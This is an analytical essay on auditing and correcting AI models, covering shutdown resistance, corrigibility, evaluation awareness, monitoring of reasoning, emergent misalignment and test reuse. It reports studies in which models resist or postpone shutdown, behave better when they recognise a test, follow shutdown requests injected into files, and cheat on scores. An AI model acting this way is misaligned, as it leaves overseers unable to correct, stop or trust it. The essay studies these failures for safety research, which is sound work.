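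When OpenAI simulated how Astra would handle tasks from OpenAI employees, it tried to account for awareness of being tested by excluding cases where either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had written about it. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference could still come from awareness if Astra more often recognises tests without mentioning them.

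Astra is also OpenAI's most robust model so far against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions in outside content, such as web pages. On OpenAI's own test of such instructions, the model's defence success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. So Astra became more resistant to adversarial prompts while its written reasoning became less useful to auditors. This shows that a more robust model isn't necessarily easier to audit by every method, but not that robustness training caused the decline. OpenAI is still investigating, and has found that Astra's greater control over its reasoning is correlated with its greater ability to work without any.

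Other developers may face a similar problem. In about 8% of the episodes in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The company is investigating alternatives such as monitoring activations.

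### Can evidence from inside a model convince anyone?

An auditor's finding may lead a company to delay or withdraw a valuable model, so it has to convince people who have reasons to doubt it. A common-sense objection to relying on interpretability is that only observed misbehaviour will convince them. Anyone can read a transcript in which a model deletes files and lies about it. But when an NLA description suggests that a model wanted to mislead a grader, the evidence is a sentence that another model wrote, and NLAs often make things up. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis without access to the activations.

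This is a good reason not to accuse a model based on one description. But internal evidence is more convincing when it correctly predicts something people can observe. The descriptions of language switching led auditors to expect a particular kind of faulty training example, and they found it. In the reward experiment, the edited description should have made the model more willing to give odd numbers, and it did. A sceptic can accept both results without trusting everything an NLA produces. Auditors could test the motive in the macro case the same way, by editing the description of the grader and checking whether the model still adds the false variable.

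The objection ignores that behavioural evidence has a weakness too. A model may behave well because it recognises a test. Internal evidence can give auditors a reason to repeat the test under more realistic conditions without proving that the model is misaligned. Even an unverified description of the model's internals can justify a repeat, because auditors lose only some time if it is wrong, though it would be a poor reason to withdraw the model.

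The most difficult case is a model that would misbehave only in a rare situation that auditors can't reproduce. Auditors might see no bad behaviour until it was too late, so the model's activations could provide the only warning. People would then have to judge that warning by the tool's record on other models, including how often it had found planted aims and how often it had raised false alarms. The experiment with the chocolate model adds a little to that record, but it involved only one misaligned model, so it can't show how often an NLA would lead auditors to judge an aligned model to be misaligned.

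## Must an AI system be predictable before it can be corrected?

Auditors traced Claude Opus 4.6's wrong-language replies to faulty training examples. A developer could delete such examples and retrain the model without being able to predict which prompts would have triggered a reply in Russian. But the developer would still want to predict whether the retraining would work.

A correction is any change meant to remove a fault. Developers can shut a system down, restrict what it may do or where people may use it, retrain it, or edit it by changing particular weights or activations directly. They might need to predict three things:

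- The system's next output. Will the chocolate model put chocolate in this omelette?
- The effect of a change. If developers train the model on ordinary recipes, will it stop exploiting errors in reward models, or will it only stop adding chocolate?
- The system's response to being changed. Will it cooperate, or will it try to avoid the change, for example by behaving well only during training?

### Does recognising a fault require a prediction?

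*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that an AI system must be predictable before people can control it, and that control includes being able to stop the system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour. It repeats the claim in *Human control redressed* that "predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence". In that study, people guessed whether a spaceship in a computer game would land safely. They were worse at predicting an AI pilot's landings than a human's, and they overestimated their own skill. An operator who can't foresee a crash can't take over in time to prevent it. *Human control of AI systems* adds that today's large models process data too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor and correct them in time.

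Bostrom and Yudkowsky value legal precedents for letting people plan. Precedents also make mistakes easier to spot, since an appeal court can compare a surprising ruling with earlier ones. Similarly, someone with no expectations about an AI system would have nothing to compare its behaviour with.

But this kind of expectation is a standard for what the system should do, rather than a forecast of what it will do. A user can see that chocolate doesn't belong in an omelette without having predicted that the system's recipe would include it. People can therefore recognise a fault after it happens without being able to predict the system's next output, although they do need to predict a crash to stop it before it happens.

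A better argument for predictability is that developers need to check whether a correction worked. If they can't infer from their tests how the corrected model will behave later, they can't tell a repaired model from one that has only learned to pass the tests.

### Predicting whether an output will be safe

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls for predicting whether a system's output will be good enough, for instance correct or safe. It doesn't call for predicting everything the system will do, since people often use AI to get outputs they couldn't have produced themselves. Its example is six self-driving cars that perform equally well on average. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so its owner can avoid winding roads. Another's failures follow no obvious pattern. The paper calls the conditions in which a system predictably works its validity envelope.

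In the simplest case, the paper measures a system's unpredictability by the error of the best available forecaster:

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{p}(i) - v\right)^2\right]$$

Here $i$ is a situation, $v$ is 1 if the outcome is good and 0 if bad, and $\hat{p}(i)$ is the forecast probability of a good outcome. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of forecasters that someone has the resources to build. If a car arrives safely on 70% of journeys and nothing distinguishes those journeys from the rest, the best forecast is always 0.7, and the average error is $0.7\times 0.3^2 + 0.3\times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If the car always succeeds on straight roads and always fails on winding ones, a forecaster that takes the road type as input has an error of zero.

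A car that crashes on every journey is perfectly predictable, so predictability isn't enough to make a system good. But it does make a system easier to restrict. An owner who knows that a car fails on winding roads can avoid those roads without repairing the car or understanding why it fails.

The paper also considers forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet. Predicting the effect of retraining is one such forecast, because the retrained model is a new system and the old model's track record may not apply to it.

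### Predicting the aim instead of the move

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to argue that people can trust a system whose outputs they can't predict. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves. If they had programmed the move they thought best for every position, it would have played no better than they did. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

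Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that designers won't be able to predict exactly how an AI system that acts safely in many fields will behave, so people would have to verify what it is trying to do. They compare its designer to an engineer who has no idea whether an aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it will be safe. They admit this position is awkward, but find it hard to see what other guarantee would be possible.

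Correcting a system doesn't require predicting its next output. If Deep Blue had started playing for draws, its programmers could have changed how it scored positions without predicting its moves. However, the rules of chess define winning, and the programmers built Deep Blue to win. Nobody wrote down a language model's aims, so developers have to infer them from an audit, and they may infer them wrongly. Deep Blue also had no moves that could affect its programmers, whereas a more capable system might be able to interfere with its own correction.

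### Corrigibility, or accepting correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) assumes that designers will make mistakes. As goals become more complex, programmers are less likely to specify them perfectly on the first try. A corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it. At a minimum, it tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

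They argue that most goals would give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent is trying to maximise $U$ and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise $U^*$. Changing its goal to $U^*$ would usually lead to less $U$, so the change is a mistake by the standard of its current goal. Knowing what the programmers intended doesn't give the agent a reason to accept the change, because their intentions aren't part of $U$.

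Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem by looking for a goal that would make an agent accept a shutdown button. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down when someone presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. If it leaves the button alone, it expects $0.5\times 10 + 0.5\times 4 = 7$ points. If it loses 1 point by disabling the button, it still expects 9, so it will disable it. Raising the reward for shutting down to 16 creates the opposite problem. The agent now expects 13 points if it leaves the button alone and 16 if it gets someone to press it, so it might do something alarming to get itself shut down.

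A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives here, but the right number changes as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a correction term that adjusts automatically. Let $U_N$ be the agent's score for its normal task and $U_S$ its score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the agent takes action $a$, the agent gets $U_S$ plus

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

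The agent now expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. But it also has no incentive to keep its ability to shut down. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because $f(a)$ compensates it for the bad shutdown.

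The agent also plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5 points. The agent values building an arm that presses the button on tails at 10 points, because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, which would mean the coin landed heads. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still open.

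Corrigibility reduces the need to predict a system's other behavior. If a system reliably accepts correction, developers can fix faults they didn't foresee and try again if a repair fails. But they have to be able to predict that it will accept correction, including after it becomes more capable.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) objects that a highly capable system that truly values accepting constraints is already aligned, so relying on corrigibility restates the alignment problem. This is partly right, since developers would still have to instil that value and verify it. But corrigibility is a narrower goal than full alignment, because a model could be wrong about many things and still be safe to correct. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as an alternative to specifying all of human value.

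A related idea is to make an agent uncertain about its goals, so that it treats a shutdown command as information about what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the agent's incentive to obey can disappear if programmers make a mistake in specifying the possible goals. The agent may then ignore a shutdown command meant to correct that kind of mistake.

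### Do current systems stop when asked?

An incentive to resist in a mathematical model doesn't show that real systems will resist. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that objects to interfering. Thorstad adds that self-preservation may conflict with an agent's other goals, such as respecting human preferences.

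Experiments suggest that whether a model resists shutdown can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Thorstad describes a test of 13 models by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who warned each model that continuing with a list of maths problems would trigger its shutdown. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

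*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models more broadly. It inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of an AI agent working on a task, then noted whether each model stopped, postponed, refused, or first checked a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. The 63,000 tests covered 150 tasks or sessions, six versions of the request, and ten positions for it in the recording.

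On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (another set of computing tasks) and 1.4% on recorded conversations with software developers. Results for individual models could differ greatly from these averages. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. A developer who tested it only on SWE-bench Verified would have badly underestimated the risk on Terminal-Bench 2.

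Some models also kept working after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine. Kimi K3 checked one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". This looks more like a preference for finishing the job than a wish to survive, but either creates the same problem for an operator who needs the system to stop immediately.

A high rate of compliance isn't always good. In a separate test without signatures, the researchers hid shutdown requests in files the agent was reading, where an attacker might put them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests and Qwen for none. But without signatures, Qwen also failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2. Developers therefore have to predict both whether a system will accept corrections and whose corrections it will accept.

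All the requests arrived as text, and an operator could presumably have ended the program from outside. The tests therefore measured willingness to stop, not the ability to prevent a shutdown. Soares and colleagues note that shutting down a simple system is straightforward, but that it becomes difficult when a system can disable the shutdown code, manipulate people or create copies without a shutdown button.

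### Catching a bad model and trying again

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman proposes a way to correct models without a theory of what makes them misaligned. Developers train a model and audit it at several points with many different methods. If they find a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They release the model once the signs are gone, and keep monitoring it.

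Bowman thinks researchers are unlikely to learn soon how to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed. The plan therefore relies on detecting a seriously misaligned model before it does irreversible harm, and doesn't require developers to predict the effect of a change in advance. He argues that a model would find it very hard to evade half a dozen good and largely independent detection methods at once, at least while its abilities are close to those of human experts. He expects both detection and retraining to become less reliable with models that reason much better than people.

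How well this works depends on the test's error rates. Suppose a developer's training method produces misaligned models 20% of the time, and the developer discards every model that fails the test and trains a new one. If $m$ is the share of misaligned models, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{passes}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)(1-a)}$$

If 200 of 1,000 candidate models are misaligned, a test that catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones will pass 40 misaligned models and 760 aligned ones, so 5% of the accepted models are misaligned. If the test catches only 30% of misaligned models, it passes 140 of them along with the 760 aligned ones, and the misaligned share rises to about 16%. That is only slightly better than the 20% with no test. A 30% detection rate is not implausibly low, given how often the agent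 in *AuditBench* failed to identify planted behaviours.

The weaker test would also mislead a developer who judged progress by the number of failures. It rejects only 100 of the 1,000 candidates, while the stronger test rejects 200, so it makes the training method look better.

This calculation doesn't require anyone to predict a model's next output or to know why it is misaligned. But it assumes that the developer knows the test's error rates and that those rates stay the same for every new candidate.

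### Why does reusing a test weaken it?

The test's error rates stay the same if the developer discards failed models and trains new ones without using the test to guide the training, but they may change if the developer trains models to pass. Matt MacDermott illustrates the difference in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so anyone who walks past can look up the translation, and a correct answer is almost no evidence that someone speaks French.

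In the worst case, training against the test teaches every misaligned model to pass. If every aligned model passes too, 20% of the accepted models are misaligned, the same share as with no test.

The plan with bumpers falls between these two methods, because developers use each failure to decide what to change. Suppose they repair the 160 misaligned models that the stronger test caught. If half the repairs remove the misalignment and half remove only the sign that the test detected, 80 misaligned models will now pass, in addition to the 40 that passed the first time. If the aligned models that failed also pass after repair, the developers will accept all 1,000 models, and 12% will be misaligned instead of 5%. This is why Bowman wants developers to fix the cause of a warning sign instead of hiding the sign.

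A long run of failures is also evidence against the training method. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that successive attempts are rarely independent because they usually share the same ideas, data and people. Suppose a developer thinks its method is equally likely to be sound (20% of models are misaligned) or hopeless (all of them are). With the stronger test, a sound method produces a model that passes 80% of the time, and a hopeless one 20% of the time. If the first model passes, it has a 24% chance of being misaligned. If two models fail and the third passes, the probability of that sequence is $0.2\times 0.2\times 0.8 = 0.032$ with a sound method and $0.8\times 0.8\times 0.2 = 0.128$ with a hopeless one. The method is now four times as likely to be hopeless as sound, and the accepted model has an 81% chance of being misaligned.

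The reply also argues that training on a test can be worthwhile if it makes enough models aligned. When a model passes the stronger test, the odds that it is aligned rise from 4:1 to 19:1, because an aligned model is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. If training on the test made it worthless, the training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 80% to 95% to do as well, and the same test could not be used to check whether it had.

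Bowman suggests that with excellent and varied bumpers, developers might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three, even a few repetitions could be too many. He acknowledges that these are guesses. He recommends adding new tests late in the process, since the earlier rounds can't have selected for models that evade them.

### Which prediction does each correction need?

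| Correction | Next output | Effect of the change | Response to being changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down | Only to prevent harm in advance | Only if stopping could cause harm | Yes, if the system can interfere |
| Restricting | Yes, but only where it is unsafe | Yes, whether the limits will hold | Yes, if the system can get around them |
| Retraining | No | Afterwards, from tests | Yes, if the system can behave differently in training |
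| Editing | No | Afterwards, from tests | Usually not during the edit |

Shutting down an AI system requires less prediction than other ways of correcting it. An operator can stop a system after seeing it do something wrong, without knowing what it would have done next. But if the harm would be irreversible, the operator has to anticipate it. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, for example when it is controlling heavy machinery.

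Restricting a system depends most on predicting its outputs, because developers have to know which situations it is unsafe in before they can keep it out of them, though they don't need to know exactly what it would do there. They also have to consider whether the system will respect the limits, which is a concern with models like Claude Mythos Preview that occasionally take reckless measures to get around technical obstacles.

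Developers can retrain or edit a model without predicting the result, as long as they keep the old version, test the new one before using it and can discard it if it is worse. They still have to predict later behaviour from the tests, so this approach is only as safe as the tests are informative. A model takes no part in an edit to its stored weights, but in reinforcement learning its answers determine how its weights change. A model that recognised it was being trained could therefore behave well during training and keep its aim.

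## Can the effects of a correction be foreseen?

Retraining a model on one subject changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects, so it can have effects nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time on new requests. Even researchers in the field were surprised that, in conversations unrelated to code, its answers also included harmful or illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans.

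This is called emergent misalignment. To measure it, Betley and colleagues asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intention behind the answers. If so, a developer can't judge a dataset by its answers alone, because the request that precedes the code can determine whether training on it is harmful.

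### Can people tell from the training data?

According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

Ye and colleagues built an automated search to study many such cases. It looks for small datasets that seem ordinary but cause models trained on them to show one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 of these datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

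They then showed machine-learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Many datasets produced several, so a random guess was right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Both figures are less impressive given that 67% of these datasets made a model resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. If only the behaviour each dataset was built to produce counts as correct, a random guess was right 12.5% of the time, the researchers 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%.

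Ordinary training data is probably easier to judge than the data Ye and colleagues used, since they looked for surprising cases. But their participants chose from a list of eight behaviours, which a developer would not have. Sometimes the data contains nothing a reader could notice. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models that became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

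### Predicting the effect from the model's activations

A model's activations might reveal an effect that people can't see in the data. In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting these vectors changes how misaligned a model becomes. Ye and colleagues list them among the tools for screening data before training. The trait names need to be read with some caution. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which uses seven such directions, treats a label like "evil" as the name of a measurement, not a psychological assessment.

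Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that doesn't need a named trait. They ran the untrained model on each of the $n$ training examples and averaged its activations $h_i$ at the last token. Then they added this average to the model's activations $a$ while it answered test questions:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h_i, \qquad \tilde{a} = a + \alpha\,\bar{h}$$

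The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The average should capture whatever the examples have in common, including patterns too faint for a reader to notice, so adding it should push the model in the same direction as training would. The researchers tried this on datasets that promote a favourite animal, leader or place without mentioning it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named that favourite, in per cent.

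| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but missed most of an enormous change, and for New York City it predicted the wrong direction. The researchers call the method reliable, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They also tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the effect of actual training, a developer couldn't identify that value before training the model. Still, the method flagged data in which a keyword search and a language model found nothing, and it took about a fifth of the computing time of actual training.

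A developer who has already trained a model can try to predict its behaviour on one subject from its behaviour on another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as DIY. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of bad answers in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another. They found that

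$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose $a$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 0.6. If 84% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.1, which predicts unsafe answers to 54% of DIY questions. With a slope $b$ of 0.3, the prediction would be 42%.

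For a given pair of domains, all five models fell near the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so when a model gave fewer unsafe DIY answers, it was mainly because it had learned less from the medical data. Updating only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice but made no difference for sycophancy, so developers have some control over how far training on unsafe advice spreads.

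But drawing such a line requires training several models and asking each one about DIY. Developers can use the method to forecast the size of a side effect they have already thought of, but it wouldn't have led Anthropic to test its business-trained model for dishonesty.

### What changed inside the misaligned models?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation before and after training the model on bad advice. They then tried steering the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable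 characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters when it first trains on ordinary text. Fine-tuning it to give bad car-repair advice strengthens an unpleasant character who would give such advice, along with that character's other traits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. There is also some evidence that such directions form early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), an "evil" direction taken from partly trained versions of Olmo-3-7B made the finished model measurably more evil, and did so consistently when those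 versions had trained on about 3 trillion tokens or more.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this account. It argues that the effect depends on the particular data and can be predicted from the original model's representations without invoking personas. In its tests, a single misalignment direction didn't predict how misalignment would shift.

The toxic persona feature, whatever it represents, gave early warning of misalignment. When the OpenAI researchers mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment test still showed 0%. The test first detected a problem at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers had to train the model before they could read the feature, so this wasn't a forecast. They had also found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and they point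 out that a brief, narrow fine-tune is easy to audit.

The repair did not require any of this knowledge. The researchers trained a model misaligned by insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, cut them to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had reduced the broad misalignment more thoroughly than the insecure coding that caused it.

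Quick repairs of this kind deserve some suspicion. Dubiński and colleagues could still elicit occasional misaligned answers with a coding cue after training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a near-immediate repair that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. This shows that a superficial property of the data can make a correction look better than it is, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result.

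### Does finding a fact tell editors where to change it?

Repair and understanding had already come apart in earlier research on editing facts. By 2023, researchers had a method called ROME that could replace a fact in a language model by changing the weights of one layer. Its inventors chose the layer with causal tracing, which estimates where a model holds a fact. For example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Random noise added to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers and see how much of the probability returns:

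$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the probability rises to 0.462, then $T$ is 0.5, and those layers seem to carry a good deal of the information.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested edits to 652 facts and found that they did not work best where $T$ was highest. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between $T$ and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding $T$ raised this only to 94.8%.

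One reason may be that the edits almost always worked, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues got much the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success. Tracing did help predict success when they made the task more like tracing, by having the edit restore the right answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

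A plausible explanation is that information about a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, and an edit can override it at almost any of them. Finding where the model stores a fact therefore doesn't necessarily show where an edit will work.

Later work on character traits shows a similar mismatch. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe advice, steering had the strongest effect in the middle layers. But when they trained a few layers at a time, training the earliest layers generally spread unsafe behaviour furthest, so the steering results wouldn't have shown them which layers to train.

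A model's internals can still help predict what an edit will do. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour affected others, for 67 behaviours in three models. Side effects were common and often ran in one direction only. The researchers used the unsteered model's representations to forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, and did so much more accurately than simple baselines. Their method addresses the developer's problem more directly than causal tracing because it predicts the result of a change rather than locating a piece of knowledge.

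### Correction by trial and measurement

Developers can also try many corrections until one works, without predicting their effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score.

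The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score $s^0_b$ and a perfect score of 1 the training had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{s_b - s^0_b}{1 - s^0_b}$$

They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

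The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The auditing agent Petri tested the models in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the corrected models did better than the originals for almost every combination of fault and conversation length. Petri's results are the better evidence, because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to test further. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

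The agents knew what each fault looked like and which methods other researchers had tried, and they had to write down the motivation for each method before training. But the leaderboard ranked methods by score, whether or not the reasoning behind them was right. Nobody had to establish what caused the sycophancy or predict which method would remove it.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated measurement than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

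Repeated measurement also creates opportunities to cheat. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs after detecting cheating in them. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

To check for side effects, the researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the model's whole 95% confidence interval on one of these tests was below the original model's, so a method that caused a small loss could pass. The tests measured abilities, so they might have missed a new fault, for example if reducing sycophancy had made a model more deceptive, as business training did to Opus 4.7. The researchers partly addressed this problem in a further experiment on two larger models, where agents had to reduce all ten faults at once.

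The approach depends on a good measurement of the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks people can't supervise well, automated research could produce convincing results with errors that nobody detects. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly to avoid this. A hidden aim has no benchmark until an auditor finds it, so researchers can use trial and measurement to correct it only after the audit has succeeded.

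### Are the errors systematic or erratic?

Measurement is also harder when a fault comes and goes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so the first model has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1.

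They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. This held even among attempts at the same science question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally or more incoherent, though that trend was noisy.

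Incoherence can rise even when a model's answers become less erratic. If the error falls from 10 to 2 and the variance from 4 to 1.5, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for mistakes on difficult tasks, at least in models of that generation. It is less informative about hidden aims, because they tested no model with a planted one. A model with a backdoor may behave consistently on every prompt and misbehave every time the trigger appears. Its error would be systematic, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger would never see it.

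Systematic errors are easier to correct than erratic ones once somebody has found them, because the developer can reproduce the fault, retrain the model and see within a few attempts whether it remains. Checking the repair of an erratic fault takes many more runs. If a model deletes the wrong file in 1% of runs and retraining halves that to 0.5%, a developer would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

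Erratic errors can be reduced without retraining. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at the same task reduces incoherence, because erratic errors partly cancel out. Combining attempts does not help with systematic errors, which every attempt repeats, and it helps little when an agent's first attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting a file.
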